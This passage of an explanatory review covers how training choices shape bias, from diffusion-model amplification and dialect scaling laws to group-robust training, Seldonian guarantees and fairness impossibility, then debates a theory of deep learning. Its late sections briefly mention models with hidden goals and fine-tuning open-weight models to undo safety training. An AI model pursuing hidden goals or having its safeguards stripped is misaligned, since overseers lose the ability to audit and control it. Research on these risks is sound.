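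Roos and colleagues found another cause in the settings a user chooses after a diffusion model has been trained. These settings control how many noise-removing steps the model takes and how strictly each step follows the prompt. The researchers trained a network on handwritten digits, 90% of which had a background colour that matched the digit. The same network produced matching colours less than 90% of the time with few steps and more than 90% with many. Following the prompt more strictly also increased the bias, probably because it pushes each picture towards the average for its class.

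When Stable Diffusion was given the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", between 94.9% and 98.7% of the pictures showed men, depending on the number of steps. Changing this one setting therefore changed the share of women about fourfold, between 1.3% and 5.1%. The researchers did not measure the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so the result shows that the bias changed, but not that the model amplified an imbalance in the data.

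This complicates Biderman and colleagues' test case, an image generator whose output should match US labour statistics. They ask what share of women the training data should contain. The answer depends on how people phrase their prompts and which settings they use, so a developer would have to specify both before a forecast could be right or wrong.

### Is fairness research uninterested in prediction?

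Biderman and colleagues describe fairness research as "largely uninterested in catching up" with the other areas. They complain that researchers measure bias after training and then try to correct it by trial and error, without being able to predict what a change in the data will do. They add that work on gender bias has not used model suites such as Pythia. However, their paper does not cite three studies of how disparities arise, two of which offer theories that predict them.

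Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested whether a network would favour a group just because it was easier to learn. They gave an image classifier two groups of equal size. The easy group required it to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, and the hard group required it to tell medium-sized mammals from carnivores. They compared the accuracy gap between networks trained separately on each group with the gap between the groups in a network trained on both. If the separate networks scored 95% and 85% and the shared one scored 94% and 78%, for example, the gap would grow from 10 points to 16, an amplification factor of 1.6.

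The shared network eventually classified every training picture in both groups correctly, but on new pictures the gap between the groups remained wider than for the separate networks. Neither unequal numbers of pictures nor a misleading clue could explain this. Bell and Sagun also found larger gaps than expected in two more realistic tasks with balanced data: estimating age from faces of people of different races, and recognising household objects from homes with different incomes.

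The study offers no theory for calculating the size of the gap. A simple measure of how different two classes look explained only about 6% of the variation in how difficult they were for a network to separate, which suggests that the gap is hard to forecast. The order of difficulty also varied between types of model. Bell and Sagun conclude that developers need to audit the trained model as well as the data.

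### Calculating the gap in advance

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, provide a theory of this kind of gap. In their model, each group's inputs follow a normal distribution, and each group has its own linear rule for the correct answer, plus noise. The learner first turns each input into $m$ random combinations of its features and then fits a linear formula to them, with a penalty on large weights. The number $m$ stands for the size of a network. The measure of amplification is

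$$\text{ADD} = \frac{\lvert R_2(\hat f) - R_1(\hat f) \rvert}{\lvert R_2(\hat f_2) - R_1(\hat f_1) \rvert}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the expected errors on the two groups, $\hat f$ is a model trained on both, and $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ are models trained on one group each. A value above 1 means that training on both groups together widened the gap.

The researchers derived formulas for these errors that hold when the numbers of examples, features and parameters are all large. The formulas agree with Bell and Sagun's finding that amplification can occur when the groups are the same size and there is no misleading clue. They also predict that, if the data has more features than examples, amplification peaks when the model has as many parameters as there are examples. Where the researchers varied training time, longer training increased amplification in models with more parameters than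 examples and mostly reduced the bias in smaller ones.

Simulations on artificial data matched the formulas closely. For a more realistic test, Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. In the theory, a model trained on one colour has extra error proportional to that colour's label noise, so the errors of two separate models should differ by an amount proportional to $0.25 - 0.05$. A single model trained on both colours should do about equally well on each, because the same rule applies to both and the cleaner red digits help it learn the green ones. As predicted, the gap in error between the colours was small when one image network trained on both and large when a separate network trained on each.

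This check covers one case in which training on both groups reduces the gap, and it used artificial groups. To apply the formulas to real people, a developer would have to estimate how each group's features vary and how noisy its labels are, which is hardest for groups with little data. The theory also leaves out nonlinear operations.

### A bias that changes sides during training

Hall and colleagues found that amplification changes during training. In *Bias in Motion* (2024), Jain, Nobahari and colleagues calculated how such changes can happen. They modelled a linear classifier that learns from one example at a time. The data has two groups with slightly different rules for the correct label, so no single classifier can suit both perfectly. When the inputs have many dimensions, the equations for the whole course of training have an exact solution.

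In the simplest case, the two groups have the same average input. Let $\rho$ be group A's share of the data, and let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the standard deviations of the two groups' inputs. Early in training, the speeds at which the classifier improves on the two groups have a ratio of about

$$\frac{\text{speed}_A}{\text{speed}_B} \approx \frac{s_A}{s_B}$$

At the end of training with a small learning rate, the classifier does better on group A if

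$$\rho\, s_A > (1 - \rho)\, s_B$$

Group size matters only in the second formula, so a small group with widely varying inputs can have the advantage at first and lose it later.

Jain and colleagues tested this on a network with one hidden layer, trained to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated. The digits 0 to 4 formed one group and 5 to 9 the other. The first group supplied only 10% of the data, but the researchers made its images stronger, with a scale of 1 against 0.2 for the second group. The first formula predicts that the network will improve about five times as fast on the small group as on the large one. The second predicts that it will end up favouring the large group, since $0.1 \times 1 = 0.10$ is less than $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. Averaged over 100 runs, the network did favour the small group first and the large one later.

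If the groups also differ in their average input and in how often each label occurs, the theory predicts an earlier phase in which the classifier relies on a misleading clue. In one of the paper's examples, this clue is right 90% of the time, and the solution implies that the classifier learns it about 160 times as fast as the true rule. The advantage can then switch from one group to the other twice, which also happened with the digits. Jain and colleagues saw a single switch with small photographs of objects when they made one group brighter and the other more numerous. As the theory predicts, group size hardly affected the results until late in that run. They report similar switches on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

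An audit of one checkpoint could therefore identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. This is the kind of prediction about the course of training that Biderman and colleagues ask for, so calling the area "uninterested" is too harsh. They are right that it is behind, because the theories describe linear models and researchers have mostly tested them on small networks with artificial groups. Nobody can use these theories to calculate how often a commercial image generator will draw a woman.

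### Which gaps close as language models grow

For language models, the best forecasts come from fitted curves. A scaling law for average loss can hide the fact that a model improves faster for some people than for others. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, therefore fit a curve to the ratio of two losses:

$$G(F) = \frac{E_{\text{group}}(F)}{E_{\text{baseline}}(F)} = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}$$

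Here $F$ is the training compute, $\gamma$ sets the starting gap, and $\Delta\beta$ is the difference between the rates at which the two losses fall. The gap narrows if $\Delta\beta$ is negative and widens if it is positive. Suppose a model's loss on a dialect is 4% higher than on US English, and $\Delta\beta$ is 0.002. Ten times as much compute multiplies the ratio of the two losses by $10^{0.002} \approx 1.0046$, so the gap grows to about 4.5%.

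Held and colleagues trained 255 models as part of the Marin project, 85 on each of three datasets, using between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOPs. They measured the models' loss on written English from several countries. Loss improved with scale on every variety of English, but not equally.

| Variety of English | Change in the gap to US English for each tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Canada | narrows by 0.3 to 0.5 points |
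| Singapore | roughly unchanged |
| Nigeria | widens by 0.3 to 0.8 points |
| Sri Lanka | widens by 0.5 to 0.9 points |

A comparison at one model size can therefore mislead. On one dataset, the smallest models did about equally well on Nigerian and Singaporean English, but at $10^{20}$ FLOPs the gap to US English was about 5% for Nigeria and 2% for Singapore. If the trend continued to the scale of Marin's largest Delphi run, which used a thousand times more compute, the Nigerian gap would widen by another 0.9 to 2.4 points.

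By contrast, gaps between academic subjects narrowed with scale on the dataset with the most scholarly text. At the smallest scale, the loss on humanities questions was 29% higher than on science and mathematics questions. By $10^{20}$ FLOPs, the loss in every subject area was within 5% of the loss in science and mathematics.

The number of English speakers online in each country, at about the time researchers collected the text samples, helps explain why the gap narrowed faster for some dialects than for others (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten dialects). It had no clear relationship with the size of the gap at the start. A developer could use the number to make a rough forecast before training, but ten dialects is a small sample, and nobody has yet tested the relationship on dialects left out of the fit.

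Held and colleagues also varied model size and the amount of data separately. Larger models trained on the same amount of text had different gaps, but training a fixed-size model on more text barely changed the gaps. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that data may not be the main cause of such disparities. The experiment supports that view only weakly. The extra text came from the same mixture, so the experiment did not test whether a larger share of Nigerian text would help, and the fixed-size model had only 40 million parameters.

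A difference of a few per cent in loss is also a poor measure of how useful a model is to someone. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) measures the effect on answers by taking questions that a model answered correctly in standard American English and asking them again in other varieties. In Singaporean English, Gemma 2B lost 21.5% of its correct answers on the broad knowledge test MMLU, Mistral 7B lost 10.0% and GPT-4o mini lost 11.2%. These models differ in their training as well as their size, so comparing them cannot show a trend with scale.

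*Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, a 2023 paper, argues that different communities may need different measures of quality. If so, a curve fitted to one measure could show a gap closing while the model still fails to do what a particular group wants.

For models that connect pictures with text, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues reported in 2025 that the pretraining data predicts a model's internal biases, and that these biases correlate with its performance on later tasks. Biderman and colleagues cite the study as evidence that bias from pretraining persists through fine-tuning, which would limit what developers can repair afterwards. Like some other fairness research, the study makes predictions from training data, but a developer can know that one dataset will lead to more bias than another without knowing how to change either to get a chosen result.

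## Changing training to reduce disparities between groups

The theories of unfair treatment mostly cover small models, but developers can change a training run and measure the result without a theory.

### Swapping pronouns late in pretraining

In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, or 7% of the run, for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones but otherwise kept the text and its order the same. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%, with the same change. The original models served as controls.

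The study measured bias with two benchmarks. WinoBias measured how often a model preferred the pronoun that fits an occupation's stereotype, such as "she" for a nurse. CrowS-Pairs measured how often a model gave the more stereotyped of two similar sentences a higher probability.

The altered text lowered the WinoBias score at every size. The largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which were more biased to begin with. The models' ability to predict the last word of a passage, tested on LAMBADA, hardly changed.

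The intervention succeeded, but it was not yet design, because nobody had calculated how far the scores would move, and the largest model overshot. The swap also went in only one direction, and a model that always prefers "she" would score 50% on a test where half the occupations have a female stereotype, the same as an unbiased model. CrowS-Pairs scores were noisy during training, and the team could not tell whether the bias itself was fluctuating or the benchmark was unreliable.

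### Training for the worst-off group

Pronouns are easy to find and replace, but many disparities come from combinations that are rare in the data, such as water birds photographed on land. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence. Suppose 95% of the examples belong to a group with a loss of 0.2 and 5% to a group with a loss of 1.0. The average is 0.24. A change that cuts the first loss to 0.1 but raises the second to 1.5 lowers the average to 0.17, so ordinary training favours it.

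Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on example $i$, and $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. The change in the example would raise this objective from 1.0 to 1.5, so group-robust training would not make it. In practice, the procedure keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high losses, lowers the others so that the total stays at one, and updates the network on the weighted loss.

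The researchers tried this on three tasks. In Waterbirds, a network has to tell water birds from land birds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land. In CelebA, it has to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, it has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The table gives percentage accuracy on new data, first on average and then for the worst group.

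| Task | Ordinary training | Group-robust training | Group-robust training, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

The new objective alone made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. A large network can fit nearly every training example, so the loss is close to zero in every group and the objective has no worst-off group to favour. The disparity appears only on new data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to keep the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by heavily penalising large weights. On Waterbirds, the penalty reduced average accuracy less than early stopping did, giving 84.6% accuracy for the worst group and 96.6% on average.

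Stopping early was not enough without the new objective, since ordinary training that stopped early classified only 6.7% of the worst-performing Waterbirds group correctly. The group-robust version had average accuracy 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ordinary training that stopped early.

The method needs a group label for every training example, so it protects only groups that someone thought to define. It improves results for the worst-performing group but doesn't make the groups perform equally.

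### Turning a fairness rule into costs

A developer who wants groups to be equal by some measure can limit the gap between them during training. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) shows how to turn such a limit into a problem where some mistakes count more than others, which ordinary training algorithms can already solve.

Suppose a bank wants to approve similar shares of two groups, but its model approves group B less often than group A. At first, every mistake adds 1 to the loss the model minimizes, so the model approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. The procedure then adds 0.3 to the loss for each approval in group A and subtracts 0.3 for each approval in group B.

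- An applicant from group B has a 40% chance of repaying. Approval now costs $0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$ on average and rejection costs 0.4, so the model approves.
- An applicant from group A has a 60% chance of repaying. Approval costs $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$ and rejection costs 0.6, so the model rejects.

The procedure retrains the model with the new penalties, measures the gap again and adjusts the penalties until the gap is within the limit. In the example, meeting the limit leads the bank to turn down the applicant who is more likely to repay.

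*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on methods for reducing bias, notes that the underlying training algorithm needs no information about the fairness rule or the groups. The approach therefore works with almost any kind of classifier. But the developer must know each training example's group, and Agarwal and colleagues' method enforces only one definition of fairness at a time. The gap between groups may also be small on the training data but larger for new people, as it was for Sagawa and colleagues' networks.

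### Returning a model only if it passes a test

Seldonian algorithms deal with this last problem by testing the model on data that played no part in choosing it. Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, give an example that works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a measure of unfairness, the largest acceptable value $\varepsilon$, and a small probability of failure $\delta$.
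2. The algorithm splits the data into two parts and uses the first to pick a candidate model.
3. On the second part, it calculates an upper limit on the candidate's unfairness that holds with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$.
4. If the limit is no higher than $\varepsilon$, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns no model and reports that it found no solution.

Let $g(\theta)$ be the model's true unfairness minus $\varepsilon$, so that a positive value means the model is too unfair. An algorithm $a$ that receives the data $D$ is Seldonian if

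$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where reporting no solution counts as fair.

Suppose a bank allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points between two groups' approval rates and sets $\delta = 0.05$. A candidate model shows a gap of 3 points on the held-out data, which contains $n$ people from each group. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/n}$. With 2,000 people per group, the margin is 4.3 points and the upper limit is 7.3, so the bank gets no model. With 10,000 per group, the margin is 1.9 points and the upper limit is 4.9, so the same model passes.

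This is close to design, because the developer fixes the property in advance and the procedure either delivers it or reports failure. An algorithm could satisfy the definition by never returning a model, so *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) also requires that, if a fair and useful model exists, the probability of finding one must approach 1 as the data grows. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) notes that with little data and strict limits, even the best algorithm may have to return no model.

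The guarantee covers the chosen measure averaged over whole groups, so a particular person may still get an unfair decision. With $\delta = 0.05$, as many as one run in twenty may return a model that breaks the limit. The guarantee also applies only to models that the algorithm itself returns, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained.

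The guarantee doesn't hold if the population changes. If the bank tests its model on applicants from one city and then opens branches in another, the held-out data no longer represents the people the bank serves. By contrast, the limit set by differential privacy holds whatever the data looks like.

Reusing the held-out data also weakens the guarantee. A developer who gets no solution may change the settings and try again. If ten unfair candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40%.

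### Measures that cannot all be equal

Some combinations of fairness rules are impossible to satisfy, however much data a developer has. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this for tools that courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Four quantities describe such a tool's results for a group:

- the base rate $p$, the share of people who do reoffend
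- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people flagged as high-risk who do reoffend
- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend

Take a group of $N$ people. The tool correctly flags $pN(1 - \text{FNR})$ of them. For every correct flag there are $(1 - \text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives

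$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1 - \text{FNR})$$

Suppose the base rate is 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in another, and that the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both. The false positive rates are then

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \cdot \frac{0.2}{0.8} \cdot 0.8 = 0.20 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.3}{0.7} \cdot \frac{0.2}{0.8} \cdot 0.8 \approx 0.086$$

Each group has 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 would not reoffend, and the tool wrongly flags 100 of them (20%). In the second, 700 would not reoffend, and the tool wrongly flags 60 of them (about 9%). Someone who would not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

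The developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.086 while keeping the PPV at 0.8. But by the formula, the group's FNR would then be about 0.66, so the tool would miss two thirds of the reoffenders in that group and a fifth in the other. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no wrong flags.

In the data on COMPAS, a commercial tool of this kind, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) were equal for both groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Better training cannot remove this conflict. A developer has to decide which measure matters most, or accept small gaps in several of them. A Seldonian algorithm required to make all three exactly equal would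 never return a useful model.

### Showing women at the rate in labour statistics

Biderman and colleagues set a target for image generators of showing women in each occupation at the rate recorded in US labour statistics. This target involves no such contradiction, but matching the training pictures to those rates still doesn't achieve it, partly because captions differ from prompts and partly because users can change the generator's settings.

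One of these settings, how strictly a picture follows the prompt, is called the guidance scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, describe its intended effect with the formula

$$p_w(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\, p(y \mid x)^w$$

where $x$ is a picture, $y$ is the prompt and $w$ is the guidance scale. With $w = 1$, the generator simply follows what it learned. A higher $w$ favours pictures that are typical of the prompt. If the typical engineer in the training data is a man, it also favours men.

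A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of all training pictures show women, and any two pictures showing the same sex fit a prompt equally well. If women make up a share $q$ of the training pictures for an occupation, the ratio of women to men in the output is $(q/(1-q))^w$.

| Occupation | Women in labour statistics | Output at $w = 7.5$ if the training data matches | Training share needed at $w = 7.5$ | Output from that training share at $w = 3$ |
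|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 16% | under 0.1% | 44.5% | 34% |
| Scientist | 48% | 35% | 49.7% | 49% |
| Nurse | 87% | over 99.9% | 56.3% | 68% |

For women to make up 16% of the engineers a model generates at a scale of 7.5, they would have to make up 44.5% of the engineers in its training pictures. If a user then lowered the scale to 3, the share of women generated would rise to 34%, so no single share in the training pictures is right for every setting.

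Real generators do not follow this calculation closely. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures for 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion at a scale of 7.5. On average, the share of women in the models' pictures was 20 to 31 percentage points lower than in the labour statistics. The pictures of engineers showed 96 to 97% men, which fits the pattern of exaggeration. But the calculation would also exaggerate the share of women in mostly female occupations, and across ten of these, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. Social workers, 82% of whom are women, appeared as women in only 22% of one model's pictures. Kim and colleagues note that researchers do not understand why generators exaggerate male occupations more than female ones.

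The gap has not shrunk steadily with newer models. It was largest in the third generation, SDXL, and smallest in the fourth, which was also the most sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In a smaller test of the generator Midjourney, *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found men in 82.1% of pictures when the prompt named an occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role.

The target can be unclear. Gupta and Brown found that "cleaner" might mean a janitor (about 29% women) or a housekeeper (about 89%). They used a weighted average of 46%, but a developer would have to settle such cases before anyone could tell whether a generator had met its target.

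### Holding a rate steady

Kim and colleagues offer a partial solution. They split a generator's total bias into two parts:

$$\underbrace{Q^w - T}_{\text{total bias}} = \underbrace{(Q^w - Q^{\text{ref}})}_{\text{guidance bias}} + \underbrace{(Q^{\text{ref}} - T)}_{\text{model bias}}$$

Here $T$ is the target share of a group, $Q^w$ is the share at the user's guidance scale and $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is the share at a reference scale. If the target is 16% women, and 20% of the generated people are women at the reference scale and 9% at the user's scale, the model bias is 4 points and the guidance bias is −11 points. Earlier methods corrected the model bias at one scale, so the share drifted from the target when users chose another.

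Their method, StayFair, reduces the guidance bias. At each step, an ordinary generator makes one prediction with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them. StayFair replaces the empty prompt with one that leans slightly towards "male" or "female". For each user prompt, a search finds how far it should lean to make the share of women about the same at the lowest and highest guidance scales. Kim and colleagues report that StayFair kept the shares steadier in three generators, including the recent FLUX.2, without making the pictures worse.

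A developer could combine StayFair with a model that already meets the target at one scale. But StayFair works when the model generates images, not during training, and it keeps a rate steady without determining what that rate is. It can't be used to calculate what the share of women in the training data should be, which is the question Biderman and colleagues ask.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

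OpenAI tried to reduce disparities between groups in DALL-E 2's images by secretly adding words to people's prompts, which did not address whether changes to training could reduce them. Users found a way to detect the additions. In July 2022, Andy Baio posted results for the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", in which the signs seemed to display the added words. Biderman and colleagues cite his post as evidence of the practice.

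In principle, editing prompts can control how often a group appears more directly than any known training method. A company could add "woman" to 16% of prompts for an engineer and "man" to the rest, and a generator that followed its prompts reliably would match those proportions. But the bias would return for anyone who used the model without the edits.

Edits to the prompt can also produce pictures that don't suit the context. Google apologised after its Gemini model drew people who appeared to be Black, Asian or Indigenous when users asked for a portrait of one of America's Founding Fathers. *More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an attempt to correct bias may have caused this. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) found that stereotypes persisted in generated pictures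 despite companies' safeguards, and even when users asked for pictures that contradicted the stereotypes.

### More women, described in the same way

A model that depicts women and men at the right rates could still be unfair if it portrays them differently. To study this, Mickel and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 to write biographies and character sketches for 63 occupations without specifying a gender, then used the pronouns in each text to determine the subject's gender.

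On average, the models wrote about women more often than men, and the share of women was higher than in labour statistics. That share hardly changed for some manual occupations, such as plumber and carpenter, but it rose even in occupations where women were already the majority. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found a similar imbalance in stories by ten language models, where women usually made up between 65% and more than 80% of the characters. Older language models had tended to write about men, so Mickel and colleagues suspect that developers intervened. If so, the developers changed the share of women but could not set it accurately.

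To compare the descriptions, Mickel and colleagues first found the words that each model used significantly more often for one gender within the same occupation. They then collected a second set of texts, explicitly requesting a woman or a man, and measured which texts the words resembled more. The words used more often for each gender were closer to those in the texts where that gender was specified. Some difference remained after they removed pronouns from the lists.

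Words about empathy, care and appearance were more typical of the texts about women, but words about family, contrary to stereotype, were more typical of the texts about men. The researchers sorted the words into these categories by hand, and others might group some of them differently. The measured resemblance did not depend on the categories, however. On average, it was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5, although GPT-4o-mini wrote about women more often.

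## Objections to a science of training

Without a theory of training, developers can swap pronouns, give a struggling group more weight or rewrite prompts, and measure the result. Some people conclude that the field doesn't need a theory. Others think that no theory is possible, that safety work can't wait for one, or that AI systems will soon do the research themselves.

### Engineering without theory

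Models have improved for more than a decade through large experiments, benchmarks and repairs. Other technologies have also advanced before a theory could explain them. Biderman and colleagues describe how the Wright brothers measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel and tabulated them in detail, well before anyone had a full theory of flight.

Biderman and colleagues accept that trial and error works, but they object that a fix found for one model may not work on the next, and that nobody can say in advance when it will fail. Their example is Google Photos, which labelled Black people as apes. Google never found the root cause and eventually turned off primate recognition, and the app still cannot identify a gorilla more than a decade after the mistake.

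Trial and error also gets more expensive as models grow. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, the theorist Jamie Simon compares training a large model to building the Golden Gate Bridge, because nobody could build the bridge ten times to see which version stood up.

The evidence favours the engineers wherever they can measure an outcome easily and try again. Marin forecast the loss of its largest Delphi run to within 0.2% by fitting curves, without explaining why the loss follows them. The case for theory is stronger when a failure is rare, appears only after release, or spoils a run that is too expensive to repeat. But the failure of trial and error in such cases does not prove that a theory would have succeeded, and nobody has a theory that Google could have used to fix its photo app.

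### Too complex or too random

One objection is that training is too complex for a science, because a large network has billions of interacting weights and learns from data that nobody can describe in a few equations. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers know the architecture, data, objective and update rule exactly, and can record every weight at every step. They can therefore measure far more of a network than neuroscientists can of a brain.

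A more precise objection comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham that applies the theory to reverse-engineering neural networks. For example, a researcher might want to find the smallest circuit that performs a task. Each component is either in the circuit or out of it, so a network with only 100 components has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible circuits. A computer that tested a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. Better computers will not make the search practical if no method is much faster than checking every circuit.

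Complexity limits on finding circuits usually apply to methods that must work on every possible network. Researchers have found useful circuits in trained networks without checking every combination of components, although they cannot prove that those circuits are complete. The objection also concerns interpreting a finished network, and forecasting the loss or when induction heads will form does not require finding the smallest circuit. Complexity theory is therefore a bigger problem for certifying what a model computes than for predicting training.

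Another objection is that training is random, so two runs of the same recipe can produce models that behave differently. Biderman and colleagues answer that thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and genetics all describe random processes with reliable statistical laws. For example, if both parents carry one copy of a recessive gene, each child has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies. Nobody can predict which children will, but among 10,000 children of such parents, the number who do will almost always be within 130 of 2,500.

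Pythia models trained with different random seeds got nearly the same average scores but disagreed on individual questions. Sometimes the runs split into separate groups, and the overall average describes none of them. A useful theory would then have to give the probability that a run falls into each group. Researchers have already shifted such probabilities in small models by changing the training data.

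Statistical laws are less useful for predicting a single outcome. A developer who knows that a model will memorise 1% of its training text still doesn't know whether it will recite a particular person's phone number. Randomness doesn't rule out a theory of training, but it may prevent the theory from making the forecasts that some people want most.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and 13 co-authors argued in April 2026 that a mathematical theory of deep learning is already taking shape. They call it learning mechanics. Mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects, and learning mechanics would describe how gradients move weights. It would predict broad quantities, such as the average loss, in typical cases. Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence:

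- Solvable cases: theorists can calculate the whole course of learning for some simple networks, such as linear ones.
- Limits: networks become easier to describe as their width or depth approaches infinity, just as the gas laws come from imagining endless particles. Many theorists believe that real networks behave like rough approximations of infinite ones, but nobody has proved it.
- Empirical laws: some measurements follow simple formulas, as loss does in scaling laws.
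- Settings: theorists can work out how one hyperparameter should change with another. With plain gradient descent, for example, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the path of training almost the same.
- Universal behaviour: different networks often learn similar things. Two image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. Networks' internal representations also seem to grow more alike as models improve, though this depends on how researchers measure similarity.

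One of the empirical laws concerns the curvature of the loss. Suppose a network has one weight, and its loss is a parabola with curvature $h$. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight's distance from its best value by

$$1 - \eta h$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots by more than the last. Take the network that multiplies its input of 2 by a single weight to reach 6. Its loss has a curvature of 8, so training diverges at any learning rate above 0.25. This is why a rate of 0.05 worked and a rate of 0.3 did not.

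The loss of a large network curves by different amounts in different directions. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained networks on their whole dataset at every step and found that the largest curvature rises until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Training should then diverge, but the curvature stays near that value and the loss keeps falling. Theorists later explained that the weights start to swing back and forth, which pushes them towards regions where the loss is less curved. Equations based on this idea closely match the paths that real networks take. Theorists still cannot explain why the curvature initially rises in realistic networks, and they have not fully extended the equations to small batches or to optimisers like Adam.

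The main criticism of learning mechanics is that most of its successes explain effects that experimenters had already found. This work is good science, but few of its results have changed how anyone trains a large model. The main exception is a set of rules for scaling hyperparameters, including maximal update parametrisation, and developers might have found those rules by experiment or from a much simpler calculation.

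In the Imbue interview, Simon replies that developers used maximal update parametrisation widely around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. He adds that large companies have teams measuring how the best settings change with scale, and considers their results an early form of theory. That definition of theory is generous, because it includes work that engineers would do anyway. The paper also lists some optimisers and data attribution methods that theory inspired.

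Simon and colleagues do not expect learning mechanics to explain everything. They compare it to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. Learning mechanics would test assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on, such as the idea that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's internal vectors. It would also explain how circuits form. Interpretability researchers would supply discoveries for theorists to explain, as they did with induction heads.

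This division leaves out much of what people hope to get from a theory of deep learning. Learning mechanics is not meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, so an auditor could not use it to find out whether a model has a hidden goal. Even if it succeeds completely, it will explain only some aspects of deep learning. There is fairly strong evidence that such a theory is developing, but much weaker evidence that it will be useful. Simon and colleagues list ten problems that they expect the theory to solve within a decade, which commits them to a test. One is to calculate the exponents of scaling laws from the data and architecture, without fitting them to training runs.

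### Safety cannot wait

Someone worried about safety might do more good by looking for failures in current models than by developing a theory of training. People already use these models, and a developer who discovers dangerous behaviour needs a repair within days. Pretraining takes much longer, and a full theory of training may take decades. A theory could even make matters worse if it mainly helps companies build more capable models. Maximal update parametrisation, the clearest practical success of training theory, makes large models cheaper to train.

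Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term repairs are often necessary, but they want to add more robust methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one argument for adding them, which is that safety fine-tuning often suppresses a capability without removing it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune to undo the suppression.

Developers can instead try to prevent a capability from forming by filtering the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. Biderman proposed the original idea for the study, so it is not an independent check on the position paper. The filter works in two stages:

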